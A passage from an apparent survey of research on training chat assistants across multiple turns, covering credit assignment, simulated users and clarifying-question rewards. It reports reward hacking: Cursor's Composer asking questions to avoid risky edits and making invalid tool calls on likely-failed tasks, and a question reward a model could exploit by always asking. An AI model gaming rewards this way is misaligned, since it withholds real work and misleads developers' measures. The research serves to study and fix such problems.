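To see whether the learned credit makes sense to people, Wang and colleagues had three experts agree on the best and worst turns in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO made the same choice in 48 of the 64 cases, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro, acting as a judge, matched the experts in 58, but Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on its judgements.

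In one tutoring conversation, after only 20 training steps, ITPO consistently gave the highest score to the turn that cleared up an ambiguity. Scores for individual words, including "with" and "please", kept fluctuating, so adding them up over a turn makes the credit steadier and easier to read.

ITPO still learns only which turns correlate with success. An assistant is more likely to write "Glad that worked!" in a conversation that has gone well, and the trained copy could reward this sentence even though it contributed nothing. REFUEL's paired continuations guard against this mistake by changing the reply while keeping the history fixed.

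### Using the user's next message

Several methods from the second half of 2026 add a signal for individual turns to the final reward. Zhao and colleagues take this signal from the user's next message, which is already part of the conversation. A turn gets +1 if the simulated user confirms something, ends the conversation satisfied or reveals information the assistant requested. It gets −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if their response is vague. The method compares each score with the scores for the same turn in parallel conversations and adds the result, at half weight, to the shared credit.

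Across nine sets of customer-service tasks, this raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one. Zhao and colleagues trained each version three times, and every run with the added signal beat its counterpart without it. For the smaller model, assigning each reaction to the wrong turn or randomising the marks removed the gain, so the gain depended on the content and timing of the reactions.

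Most of the improvement came from telecom support, where users carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened. On one set of telecom tasks, the larger model's success rate rose from 26% to 84%. In other settings, a user's reaction can be a poor guide to progress. In the television example, the shopper answered both questions, so both questions would get +1. If a user argued with correct advice, the assistant would get −1. *EIBench* has a similar weakness, since its signal for each turn rewards making the user less upset or more willing to engage, which could discourage unwelcome advice. Both methods also count the final outcome, which should limit these problems.

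Measuring information directly distinguishes the two questions better. Li and colleagues reward a question by how much the user's response helps a frozen model predict the right answer. They add this reward only to that question, while the final reward still goes to every turn. The age of the old television wouldn't help predict which new one suits the shopper, so asking about it would earn nothing extra.

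*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) combines the information gained immediately with an estimate of how well the conversation can go from there. A question that yields nothing new gets the average estimate for that point in the conversation minus a penalty, so it ranks below a typical alternative. The method caps the reward for information so that one very productive question doesn't dominate the comparison.

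Credit can take the form of written feedback instead of a number. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns the simulated user's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The notes guide training, but the assistant writes its replies from the ordinary conversation alone.

### Cost, noise and readability

| Method | Extra work | Main source of error | What a developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
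| Shared credit | None | Everything else that happened in the conversation | The final score |
| REFUEL | Two continuations for each turn it trains on | Luck in how the two continuations go | Two conversations that differ from one reply onwards |
| MTPO | Pairs of whole conversations and a second network | The network's predictions | Which conversation won |
| Sotopia-RL | An AI judge's reading of each conversation, then a reward model | The judge's hindsight | A rating for each utterance |
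| ITPO | A reward model that learns during training | Turns that accompany success without causing it | A score for each turn, without reasons |
| Zhao and colleagues | Almost none | Reactions that don't reflect progress | The user's reaction to each turn |

REFUEL arguably best measures what a reply caused, but its continuations take more computation as the conversation gets longer. A judge's ratings take less computation and are easier to check, though a plausible rating can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared ITPO with judge-assigned weights but not with REFUEL or MTPO, so it is hard to say which of these methods works best for a given amount of computation.

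Scores that can be negative are easier to interpret than shares of a reward. *TRACE* (2026), a study of search agents, gives one failed six-turn search the credits +1.42, −0.10, +0.82, +0.08, −3.41 and −0.97. A developer can see from these that the search went wrong at turn 5. Norm-ITPO would not reveal this, because it gives every turn a reward of 0 when a conversation fails with R = 0.

### When final feedback is scarce

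All these methods need many conversations with a final score. Some outcomes arrive too rarely for that, such as whether a student passes an exam or a customer renews a subscription. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, train a family of policies on plentiful single-turn feedback and use the scarce long-term feedback only to choose among them, so they don't need to divide the final reward among the turns.

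In one experiment, the policies differed in how they weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. An AI judge assessed the user's satisfaction after five turns, and a second policy learned from that verdict which balance suited each type of user, such as a child or an expert. Matching the balance to the user type led to better final verdicts than using one balance for everyone.

Choosing among a few policies takes far less data than training one from scratch. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, where single-turn feedback had already determined 49 of them, the method needed about 98% less long-term data. However, the method can only pick the best policy in the family, so if they all guess instead of asking questions, it will pick one that guesses. A developer could avoid this by including policies that differ in how readily they ask.

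## Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Most methods that score a reply by its later effects need a user to continue the conversation, and in nearly every experiment so far a language model has simulated that user. A clarifying question's score therefore depends on whether the simulated user gives a useful answer.

Suppose the most likely reading of a request is right 80% of the time, a correct answer scores 1, and an extra exchange subtracts 0.1. If the simulated user always responds clearly, asking scores an average of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which beats the 0.8 for answering at once. Now suppose 70% of real people respond clearly, 20% say something like "just tell me", which leaves the assistant with its original guess, and 10% leave. Asking then scores an average of 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.76, so the assistant should answer real people at once, but training with the simulated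 user would teach it to ask.

Language models are prone to this error when they play users, because developers have trained them to be helpful and explicit. In tests for *MIMESIS*, a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82–84% when any of three leading AI models played the user. With two small models that had no training as simulators, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users.

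Role-playing models also almost never ended a conversation when Suh and colleagues replayed real ones and checked at each point whether the simulated user would continue. This was true even where the real person had stopped. An assistant trained with such a user can ask a pointless question without the user leaving.

The simulator's instructions can have a similar effect. Suh and colleagues, for example, reused CollabLLM's instructions, which tell the simulated user to start vaguely and make little effort. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that training with simulated users who held back information led the model to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations.

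Real users can be less forthcoming than simulated ones. For *MIMESIS*, researchers at Meta had GPT-5.6 look for difficult behaviour in 2,155 real conversations. It found 78 cases in which a user declined to answer a clarifying question or answered only part of it. In the most common pattern, with 285 cases, users judged a reply by a standard they had never stated. A good question might have brought that standard out. So a simulator that leaves out these habits could make clarifying questions look more or less useful than they are.

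### One assistant, several simulators

Suh and colleagues measured how much the choice of simulator matters to real users. They trained copies of the same assistant, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with the same algorithm (GRPO) and the same two AI judges, changing only the simulated user. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges. The judges knew the user's goal and scored the conversation as a whole.

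All the simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model. Three of them used prompts:

- The simplest role-player wrote every user message itself.
- The second began with a real person's first message and wrote the rest.
- The third also received a random personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

The fourth simulator instead learned from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict what users wrote and when they ended the conversation.

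In the main test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player won 50.6% of choices against the untrained assistant, so its training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player. Participants often described the simulator-trained assistant's replies as more personal and more attentive to the conversation.

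People rated only assistants trained with the simplest role-player, so it is unknown how they would have rated assistants trained with the better ones. The table compares all the versions using AI judges. WildBench is a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for the final reply. The other columns give scores out of 100 for simulated conversations. The "newer" simulator was trained on a later set of WildChat conversations, and no assistant was trained with it.

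| Assistant's training | WildBench checklist | Talking to simplest role-player | Talking to fine-tuned simulator | Talking to newer fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simplest role-player | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real first messages | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with varied personalities | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
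| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Single replies to real histories | 61.0% | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.9 |

Making the role-player more realistic narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it. When the simplest role-player played the user, all the trained assistants looked about equally good. Differences appeared only when a fine-tuned simulator played the user, and they grew as conversations went on. A developer who tests an assistant with the same simulator used to train it can therefore miss the problem.

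Even the fine-tuned simulators overstated how much training helped. When one of them played the user, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people had no preference between the two. This may be partly because the participants only did writing tasks. The judges may explain more of the gap, because the same two judges were used in training and in these simulated conversations. The assistant may have learned to satisfy their preferences, and making the simulated users more realistic can't correct for that.

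A larger model doesn't always make a better simulated user. When Suh and colleagues switched the role-player with varied personalities to a newer model of 14 or 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, no significant improvement on the previous 57.7%. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely.

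None of these measures counts clarifying questions. The advantage was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. This fits the idea that realistic users teach an assistant to adapt to people, but asking questions may have been only a small part of that adaptation.

### Whole conversations against single replies

The last row of the table comes from the most direct test of reply-level scoring in this literature. In an appendix, Suh and colleagues trained another copy of the assistant on single replies to real WildChat histories, with no simulated user, keeping the judges, scoring rubric and algorithm the same.

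On WildBench, this copy beat every assistant trained with a role-player, winning 63.0%, 57.3% and 57.9% of comparisons. It tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3%. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points, whichever simulator played the user.

Training on whole conversations was worse than single-reply training when the simulated user was a role-player, and at best slightly better when the simulator had learned from real people. Replacing reply-level scores with simulated conversations adds a new source of error, which can outweigh the benefit of seeing later turns.

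But each test favors the assistant whose training it resembles. WildBench provides a real conversation history and scores one final reply, as single-reply training does. It can't reward an early question, because the earlier turns are already fixed. If the assistant asks a question in its final reply, nobody answers, and the reply probably fails most of its checklist. The simulated conversations favor the other assistant, because they resemble its training and use the same judges.

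The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of counting later turns, because the conversation histories differed too. They were real in single-reply training, which ignored later turns, and mostly invented in the method that counted them. To separate the two effects, researchers could use the fine-tuned simulator for both assistants and score one on each reply and the other on the whole conversation.

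The single-reply judges also had an advantage over ordinary annotators. They didn't have to guess what the user wanted, because their rubric included a summary of the user's goal that an AI model had extracted from the full recorded conversation. They still couldn't see what a question would lead to.

The 283 participants never tried the assistant trained on single replies, so their choices don't settle the matter. Like ordinary annotators, they also had to pick between a question and a finished draft before seeing what the question would lead to, so their choices could miss delayed benefits. They did know their own goals, though, and the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator tended to rise in later turns. A study that gives each person one assistant throughout, as CollabLLM's did, would be a fairer test of clarifying questions.

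### Harder users are not always more useful

Since cooperative simulators are misleading, a developer might try training with difficult ones. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this by replacing each sentence from a simulated user with "[inaudible]" with a fixed probability of up to 40%. The user's goals and knowledge stayed the same, and the user didn't know which sentences had been replaced.

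The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 completed retail support tasks and hotel, train and restaurant booking tasks. For "weak" users, each sentence had a 40% chance of being dropped.

| Trained with | Retail, clear users | Retail, weak users | Bookings, clear users | Bookings, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear users | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Weak users | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

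Every assistant did worse with weak users, but training with them didn't improve results by more than the variation between runs. Neither did mixing clear and weak users or making the users gradually harder.

Asking more often didn't help either. The assistant asked about five times as often after a message with missing sentences when a prompt warned it that the customer's message might be incomplete, but booking success changed by less than 2 points. Bao and colleagues then went back to 150 places where a deletion seemed to have removed something the task needed. Restoring the deleted sentence raised success by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the cases that passed a check of the labels. Asking after every deletion recovered only 12%, so the timing of a question mattered more than the number of questions.

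Dividing the credit more finely did help. In their method, STAGPO, the assistant writes a hidden note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap. Training then compares turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation. A turn gets extra credit if its conversation ended better than others that passed through that situation.

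STAGPO raised the success rate on bookings with weak users from 72.0% with ordinary GRPO to 76.8% for a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger one. In a check with the smaller model, writing the notes without comparing turns gave only 60.1%, so the comparison must have been mainly responsible for the improvement. The larger model's results come from single runs.

These findings are compatible with those of Suh and colleagues. Random deletions make a simulated user harder to understand but no more like a real person. Real people seldom mark where they have left something out, and they also change their minds, misremember and give up. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to users who leave things out as people normally do.

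### Simulators that learn from people

Later simulators are designed to capture more of how people behave. The one in *MIMESIS* learned first from human conversations and then from people's explanations of why they wrote each message. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits, such as adding requirements late or giving partial answers, at plausible moments.

The researchers trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both with nine other simulated users. The first agent scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. The coaching notes on individual replies raised its average to 31.1 and again improved its score with every user.

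A copy of the agent rereads its reply with the note in view, and training gives more weight to the words that the note makes more probable. Both versions trained with the same simulator, so comparing them isolates the gain from the notes well. But every user in these agent tests was simulated, and the study by Suh and colleagues shows that an assistant can look much better to simulated users than to people.

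Simulators that learn from people also have faults. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* that prompted models stick to the task but sound unnatural, while fine-tuned ones sound natural but wander off or stop early. If a simulated user stops early, a good question looks worthless because the assistant never gets to use the answer. This would bias training against questions, the opposite of a role-player's effect.

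Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of the task's requirements, ended the conversation properly, avoided basic errors such as repeating itself, and wrote messages that at least one of three detectors classified as human-written. The fine-tuned simulator from Suh and colleagues produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most natural of the prompted models, passed a detector only 10.2% of the time.

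Their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, passed 46.2% of the time. Its training rewarded it for conveying the task and for fooling a detector, which the researchers retrained every 25 steps. When they didn't retrain the detector, the simulator learned to beat it within 75 steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns. UserLM-2.0 was trained on much the same criteria as the test, so its lead may overstate how much better it would be for training assistants. The older simulator passed only 14.1% of the time but still produced an assistant that people preferred, so a simulator can be useful even when it is not very convincing.

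Training the assistant can also make a good simulator less accurate. A fine-tuned simulator has learned how people respond to the assistants in its data. As training changes the assistant, its conversations stop resembling that data, and the simulated user may start to behave unrealistically in ways the assistant can exploit. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversation histories and simulating only a few turns. This gives errors less time to build up, but they acknowledge that it can miss later benefits.

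### Learning from what real users write next

An assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator learns from real follow-up messages indirectly. Developers can also train the assistant on those messages directly, treating each one as evidence about the previous reply. If a user writes "I said YES or NO only", the message shows what the assistant got wrong.

This evidence is plentiful. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the user messages in a million WildChat conversations. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% tried again with a correction, a clarification or other feedback, 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and only 1% expressed satisfaction.

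When a user's message contained feedback, Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite the previous reply in light of it. They then used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the rewrite to the original. The model also received a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from their past conversations. On real requests held back for testing, an AI judge preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training.

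Most of that gain occurred even without the users' feedback. When the model rewrote its replies without seeing the follow-up, training still raised the figure to 46.3%. The follow-ups added about 6 points, which is useful but much less than the total gain.

Rewriting works well when the user's follow-up points out a mistake the model could have avoided, but less well when it contains new information. The user who asked for a weekend itinerary, for example, received one for Paris and then mentioned their small children. The rewrite would be a child-friendly itinerary, and training would treat it as the better reply to a request that never mentioned children. The model might learn to assume that travellers have children, but it wouldn't learn to ask who is travelling, because neither reply in the pair is a question. The summary of the user's history would help only if the user had mentioned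 the children before.

A second method skips the rewrite. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message, o, as a hint and measure how the probability of each word in its earlier reply changes. Each word yᵢ gets the score

A(yᵢ) = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)

where x is the conversation up to the reply and π is the model's own probability. Training makes words with positive scores more probable and words with negative scores less so. If the user asks for an email to be more formal, "Hey" gets a negative score.

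Training Qwen3 8B on about 14,000 conversations raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test from 83.9% to 85.0%. The gains are small, but the method needs no reward model, labels or simulated users.

The formula appears to have a serious flaw when it scores clarifying questions. Suppose the model asks which sport the user means, and the user replies "soccer". Given that reply as a hint, the model would name the champion instead of asking. If the probability of asking falls from 20% to 1%, the question as a whole scores ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3, so training would discourage the question because it got the information the model needed.

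When a user corrects a wrong guess, that guess gets a negative score, which pushes somewhat the other way. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. The benchmarks Kleine Buening and colleagues used score single replies, so they wouldn't show a change in how well the model asks clarifying questions. A user's objection may also count against correct advice, as in the method of Zhao and colleagues.

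Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the hint could come with principles for interpreting feedback. A coaching note like those in *MIMESIS* might also help, because it can say that asking was a good idea without revealing the user's answer.

### Silence, noise and delay

Kleine Buening and colleagues used a collection of about 20,000 conversations, some 6,000 of which end after a single exchange. The method can't use these because the user never sent another message. Some of these users got what they wanted, while others gave up or believed a wrong answer, but none of them said why they left.

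Leaving these conversations out distorts the comparison between answering and asking. A correct answer often ends the conversation and so drops out of the data, while a wrong one draws a correction and stays in. Counting every silent exit as a failure would be no better, because it would penalize answers that satisfied users immediately. Silence after a clarifying question is easier to interpret, because the user has left without the answer they came for.

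Real users' messages are also noisy. Jin and colleagues found low-quality requests, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. Training on rewrites raised their model's win rate by only 2.5 points without filtering, and by about 23 points with it. But a reward model did much of the filtering, discarding any rewrite it scored below the original reply. Scores for individual replies therefore still determined which rewrites the assistant learned from, and a reward model that undervalues clarifying questions would discard rewrites that contain them.

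Kleine Buening and colleagues had less trouble with noise. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the unrelated message hardly changed the scores of the words in the email. Training on a random sample of WildChat still improved two benchmarks slightly, though it lowered performance on difficult mathematics and coding prompts by 0.6 points. The method can't distinguish sincere feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

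Using people's conversations also raises privacy concerns. A summary of someone's tastes and expertise, like those Jin and colleagues created, can reveal a lot about them. Suh and colleagues limited their study to writing tasks partly because open-ended requests, such as rewriting a personal email, would have exposed private information. Afterwards, they searched the messages for personal details. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent when developers train on user conversations, while Jin and colleagues leave privacy protection to future work.

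Real feedback is also slow. One training run by Suh and colleagues used about 100,000 simulated conversations in three days and updated the assistant throughout. To do the same with real users, a developer would have to release each new version and wait for people to talk to it. A large service has enough users for this, but those users would be exposed to every mistake the assistant made during training. Recorded conversations avoid the wait, but they show how people reacted to older models. The WildChat data that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, for example, contains replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

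Logs also show only what happened after the one reply that was sent. Users may write a follow-up message before they have acted on the advice, just as they may give a thumbs-up too early.

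## When models learn to ask too much

Real users' reactions can also teach a model to ask more than it should. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how customers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe one cycle of this training:

1. Cursor releases the current version of the model to customers.
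2. The editor records what they do next, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. An update to the model's weights makes well-rewarded behaviour more probable.
4. Cursor tests the updated model and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained rather than an older one. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages were 3.13% less common, and delays were 10.3% shorter. These gains are modest, but whether someone keeps an edit is a better measure than a thumbs-up because it depends on what they do with the code after reading it.

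Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower its score. Clarifying questions didn't carry that risk because they contained no code, and Composer learned to ask them to put off risky edits. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing falls steeply if this is left unchecked.

Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, while a question scores 0. If the user has a probability *p* of keeping the edit, editing has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, which is below 0 when *p* is below 50%. The table applies this to three invented tasks. Its last column instead scores a question by the edit that follows it, minus 0.1 for the delay.

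| Task | Chance the user keeps an edit made now | The same chance after a question | Score for editing now | Neutral score for asking | Score for asking that counts the later edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Difficult but clear | 40% | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 90% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

With the neutral score, asking scores 0.2 higher than editing on both the difficult task and the ambiguous one, although the question helps only on the ambiguous one. On the difficult task, the programmer answers a question that brings the model no closer to a good edit. The model can then ask another question and score 0 again.

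In this simple version, the model would still edit whenever success was more likely than not. Jackson and colleagues say that in their system the incentive never reversed, because of a quirk in the reward function that they don't describe. Scoring each edit relative to the average edit would be one way to produce this effect. Suppose three kinds of edit are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the weakest kind scores −0.2 and the model does better to ask. Once it stops making those edits, the average rises to 0.8, and edits worth 0.7 fall below it.

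Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and reports that it changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. It doesn't give details of the change or say how often Composer now asks clarifying questions.

Cursor had already closed a similar loophole. It used to discard examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a terminal command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so Cursor began counting them as failures. The same fix would not have worked for questions, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous.

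This is the horizon problem in reverse. A score that leaves out later turns usually fails to show a question's benefit, but here it failed to show that some questions had no benefit.

### Paying for good questions

Some researchers keep scoring replies one at a time but reward questions directly. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained an assistant for bookings and travel with the reward

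R = R_format + R_clarify

The format reward is 1 if the reply contains private reasoning and then a clarifying question, each inside its own markers. A reply with only one of them can get partial credit. The other part of the reward comes from an AI judge, which gives 1 to a good question and 0 to a poor question or none. The judge considers whether the question is relevant, clear, specific, connected to the conversation and constructive.

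This is an easy fix for the horizon problem because the developer can reward a question immediately, without knowing the right answer or waiting for the conversation to end. It also helps when earlier training has made questions rare, because any good question in a group of replies stands out.

Acikgoz and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 25,000 synthetic conversations, then tested it with a simulated user.

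| Training | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Imitation | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |

Conversations became shorter, so rewarding questions did not make the model ask endlessly in this test. But a model trained with DPO did almost as well without rewards for individual questions. It learned from pairs of conversations in which the one with questions succeeded and the one without them failed. The training conversations may therefore have mattered more than the judge's scores.

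The reward also never favours a direct answer. A good question can earn 2 points, while an answer earns nothing from the judge and at most partial credit for its format. A model that maximised this score would ask a question even if the user wanted the boiling point of ethanol. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise excessive questions and that a model could exploit this.

The experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues gave the model little opportunity to ask too many questions. They built the training conversations around ambiguities, and the test tasks came from the same collection of booking goals as the training data. The model's reasoning late in training hints at the problem, though. It wrote that it should confirm the user's travel plans "to avoid any mix-ups". Acikgoz and colleagues treat this as more careful thinking, but it could also lead to needless confirmations.

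The judge also isn't prompted to check whether the question is necessary. For the request about the highest-paid football player, a question about the time period is relevant, clear and specific, so it would probably score 1, even though it changed nothing in the example from Zhang and colleagues.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) adds penalties to this kind of reward. Its training requests have missing details, and a rubric lists what the assistant should find out. Before the last turn, a question earns 1.0 if it covers the whole list and 0.8 if it covers part, but loses 0.8 if it covers none. An early answer loses 2.0. On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong one loses 1.0, and another question loses 2.0.

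These numbers discourage a model from asking irrelevant questions or continuing to ask questions for too long. They suit requests that lack necessary information, but if a developer applied them to a complete request, the model would be penalized for answering immediately, which is the right reply.

Training therefore also needs to include clear requests and reward the model for answering them directly. The reward that Li and colleagues use includes a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request but none for answering a clear one directly. That may be part of why training made their model ask more unnecessary questions, as it did with CollabLLM.

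### Charging for words and turns

The alternative is to reward the result and penalize each question. Zhang and colleagues' tie rule is the smallest possible penalty, since a question loses only if it improves nothing. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* goes further by applying a fixed penalty to each question and each word of the final answer.

The table shows how training with these penalties changed Gemma 2 9B's results on AmbigQA, averaged over nine combinations of penalties. The reward is accuracy, scored out of 100, minus the penalties.

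| Assistant | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Reward when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Knows the prices, no training | 67% | 65% | −15.0 |
| Trained with the prices | 40% | 26% | 31.4 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 36% | 20% | 42.1 |

Before training, the model asked clarifying questions about clear requests almost as often as about ambiguous ones. Training cut the unnecessary questions by more than half, though much of the improvement in reward came from the model listing several answers less often. Choosing the best reply in hindsight would still mean asking about some clear requests, partly because asking had no penalty in a third of the penalty combinations.

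A price per question treats a short question and a rambling one alike. Ta and colleagues instead charge for every token the assistant writes. Their reward for a conversation is

R = U − λ × (assistant's tokens) − P

Here U is 1 if the assistant identifies the user's meaning and 0 otherwise, λ is the amount deducted per token, and P is the sum of penalties. The assistant gets a penalty for asking about something that doesn't separate the possible meanings, for asking again once the meaning is clear, and for failing to commit to an answer within the limit. It also gets one when the user replies vaguely, contradicts themselves or refuses to answer.

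*Regret* in this benchmark is how much less a model earns than a reference planner, a program that knows the possible meanings and which questions separate them:

regret = R(planner) − R(model)

Dividing this by R(planner) − R(best immediate answer) gives the normalised regret. A value of 0 means the model does as well as the planner. A value of 1 means its questions gained nothing over the best immediate answer, and above 1 it would have done better not to ask.

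| Model | Success | Rounds of questions | Cost of tokens | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 4.58 | 0.48 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout succeeded equally often, but Llama asked almost twice as many questions and scored a third lower. About half of the difference in score came from extra words and half from penalties. By this measure, Llama's questions were hardly worth asking, even though it identified the user's meaning four times out of five.

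K2-Think V2 is a less clear example of asking too much. It asked three times as many rounds of questions as Gemini, but its token penalty was 33 times as large. Its very poor score comes mostly from the length of its messages, and a penalty per question would have hurt its score far less.

Regret probably overstates how much the models could improve. Adding a model's reward to its regret gives the planner's reward, which is almost exactly 1 for most models. The planner therefore loses almost nothing to the penalty for words, while even the tersest model lost about 0.1. An assistant that has to write sentences can't match this planner. Ta and colleagues describe regret as relative to the benchmark, not to the best possible conversation.

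The right number of questions also depends on the user and the task. When the simulated user became contradictory, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 rounds of questions instead of 1.1, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.40. Grok 4.1 Fast's reward was 0.59 on factual questions but −0.06 on product searches, where it asked an average of 2.9 rounds. A developer who sets the penalty for asking questions using one kind of conversation may get too many questions in another.

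No formula gives the right penalty for asking a question. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that turn a business problem, such as planning delivery routes, into a mathematical model. They hid an average of 1.8 requirements per problem, such as whether a courier must return to the depot. With multiple-choice questions, a basic method asked an average of 2.4 questions per problem and found all the important requirements 51% of the time, while their own method asked 10.0 and found them all 68% of the time.

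If finding everything is worth 1, those extra questions are worthwhile only if asking each one subtracts less than about 0.02. They could be well worth asking when a company is about to plan its deliveries, since one missing rule can change the whole model, but they would be absurd for the football question.

### How people respond to questions

The penalty for asking a question should reflect how much questions burden real people, and some evidence suggests that a few good ones burden them little. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or finding an apartment. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. These participants rated the questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

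They were also more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 against 4.9 out of 7) and felt that it understood them better. They requested changes based on personal taste after 11% of answers, down from 19%. The researchers had selected the best of several candidate questions, so people might have responded less well to worse ones. Zheng and colleagues review earlier research on web search in which good questions improved people's results and poor ones hindered them.

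The questions also made people less careful. Each participant saw three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one recommended a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the user needed it installed within a week.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
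| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the chatbot used people's preferences when it had asked about them and picked options at random when it hadn't. But the flaws were just as serious in both groups. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted an answer whose flaw concerned a topic the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when the flaw concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the exchange itself or the more personal answer made people less cautious.

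A training reward based on acceptance can therefore overstate a question's value. If a user keeps a faulty edit because the assistant's questions made it seem thorough, a reward like Cursor's will count the edit as a success. A developer who relied on users' approval to set the penalty for asking a question would then set it too low.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down when their models should ask. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, included an instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, this was a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document.

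In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI tells the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate.

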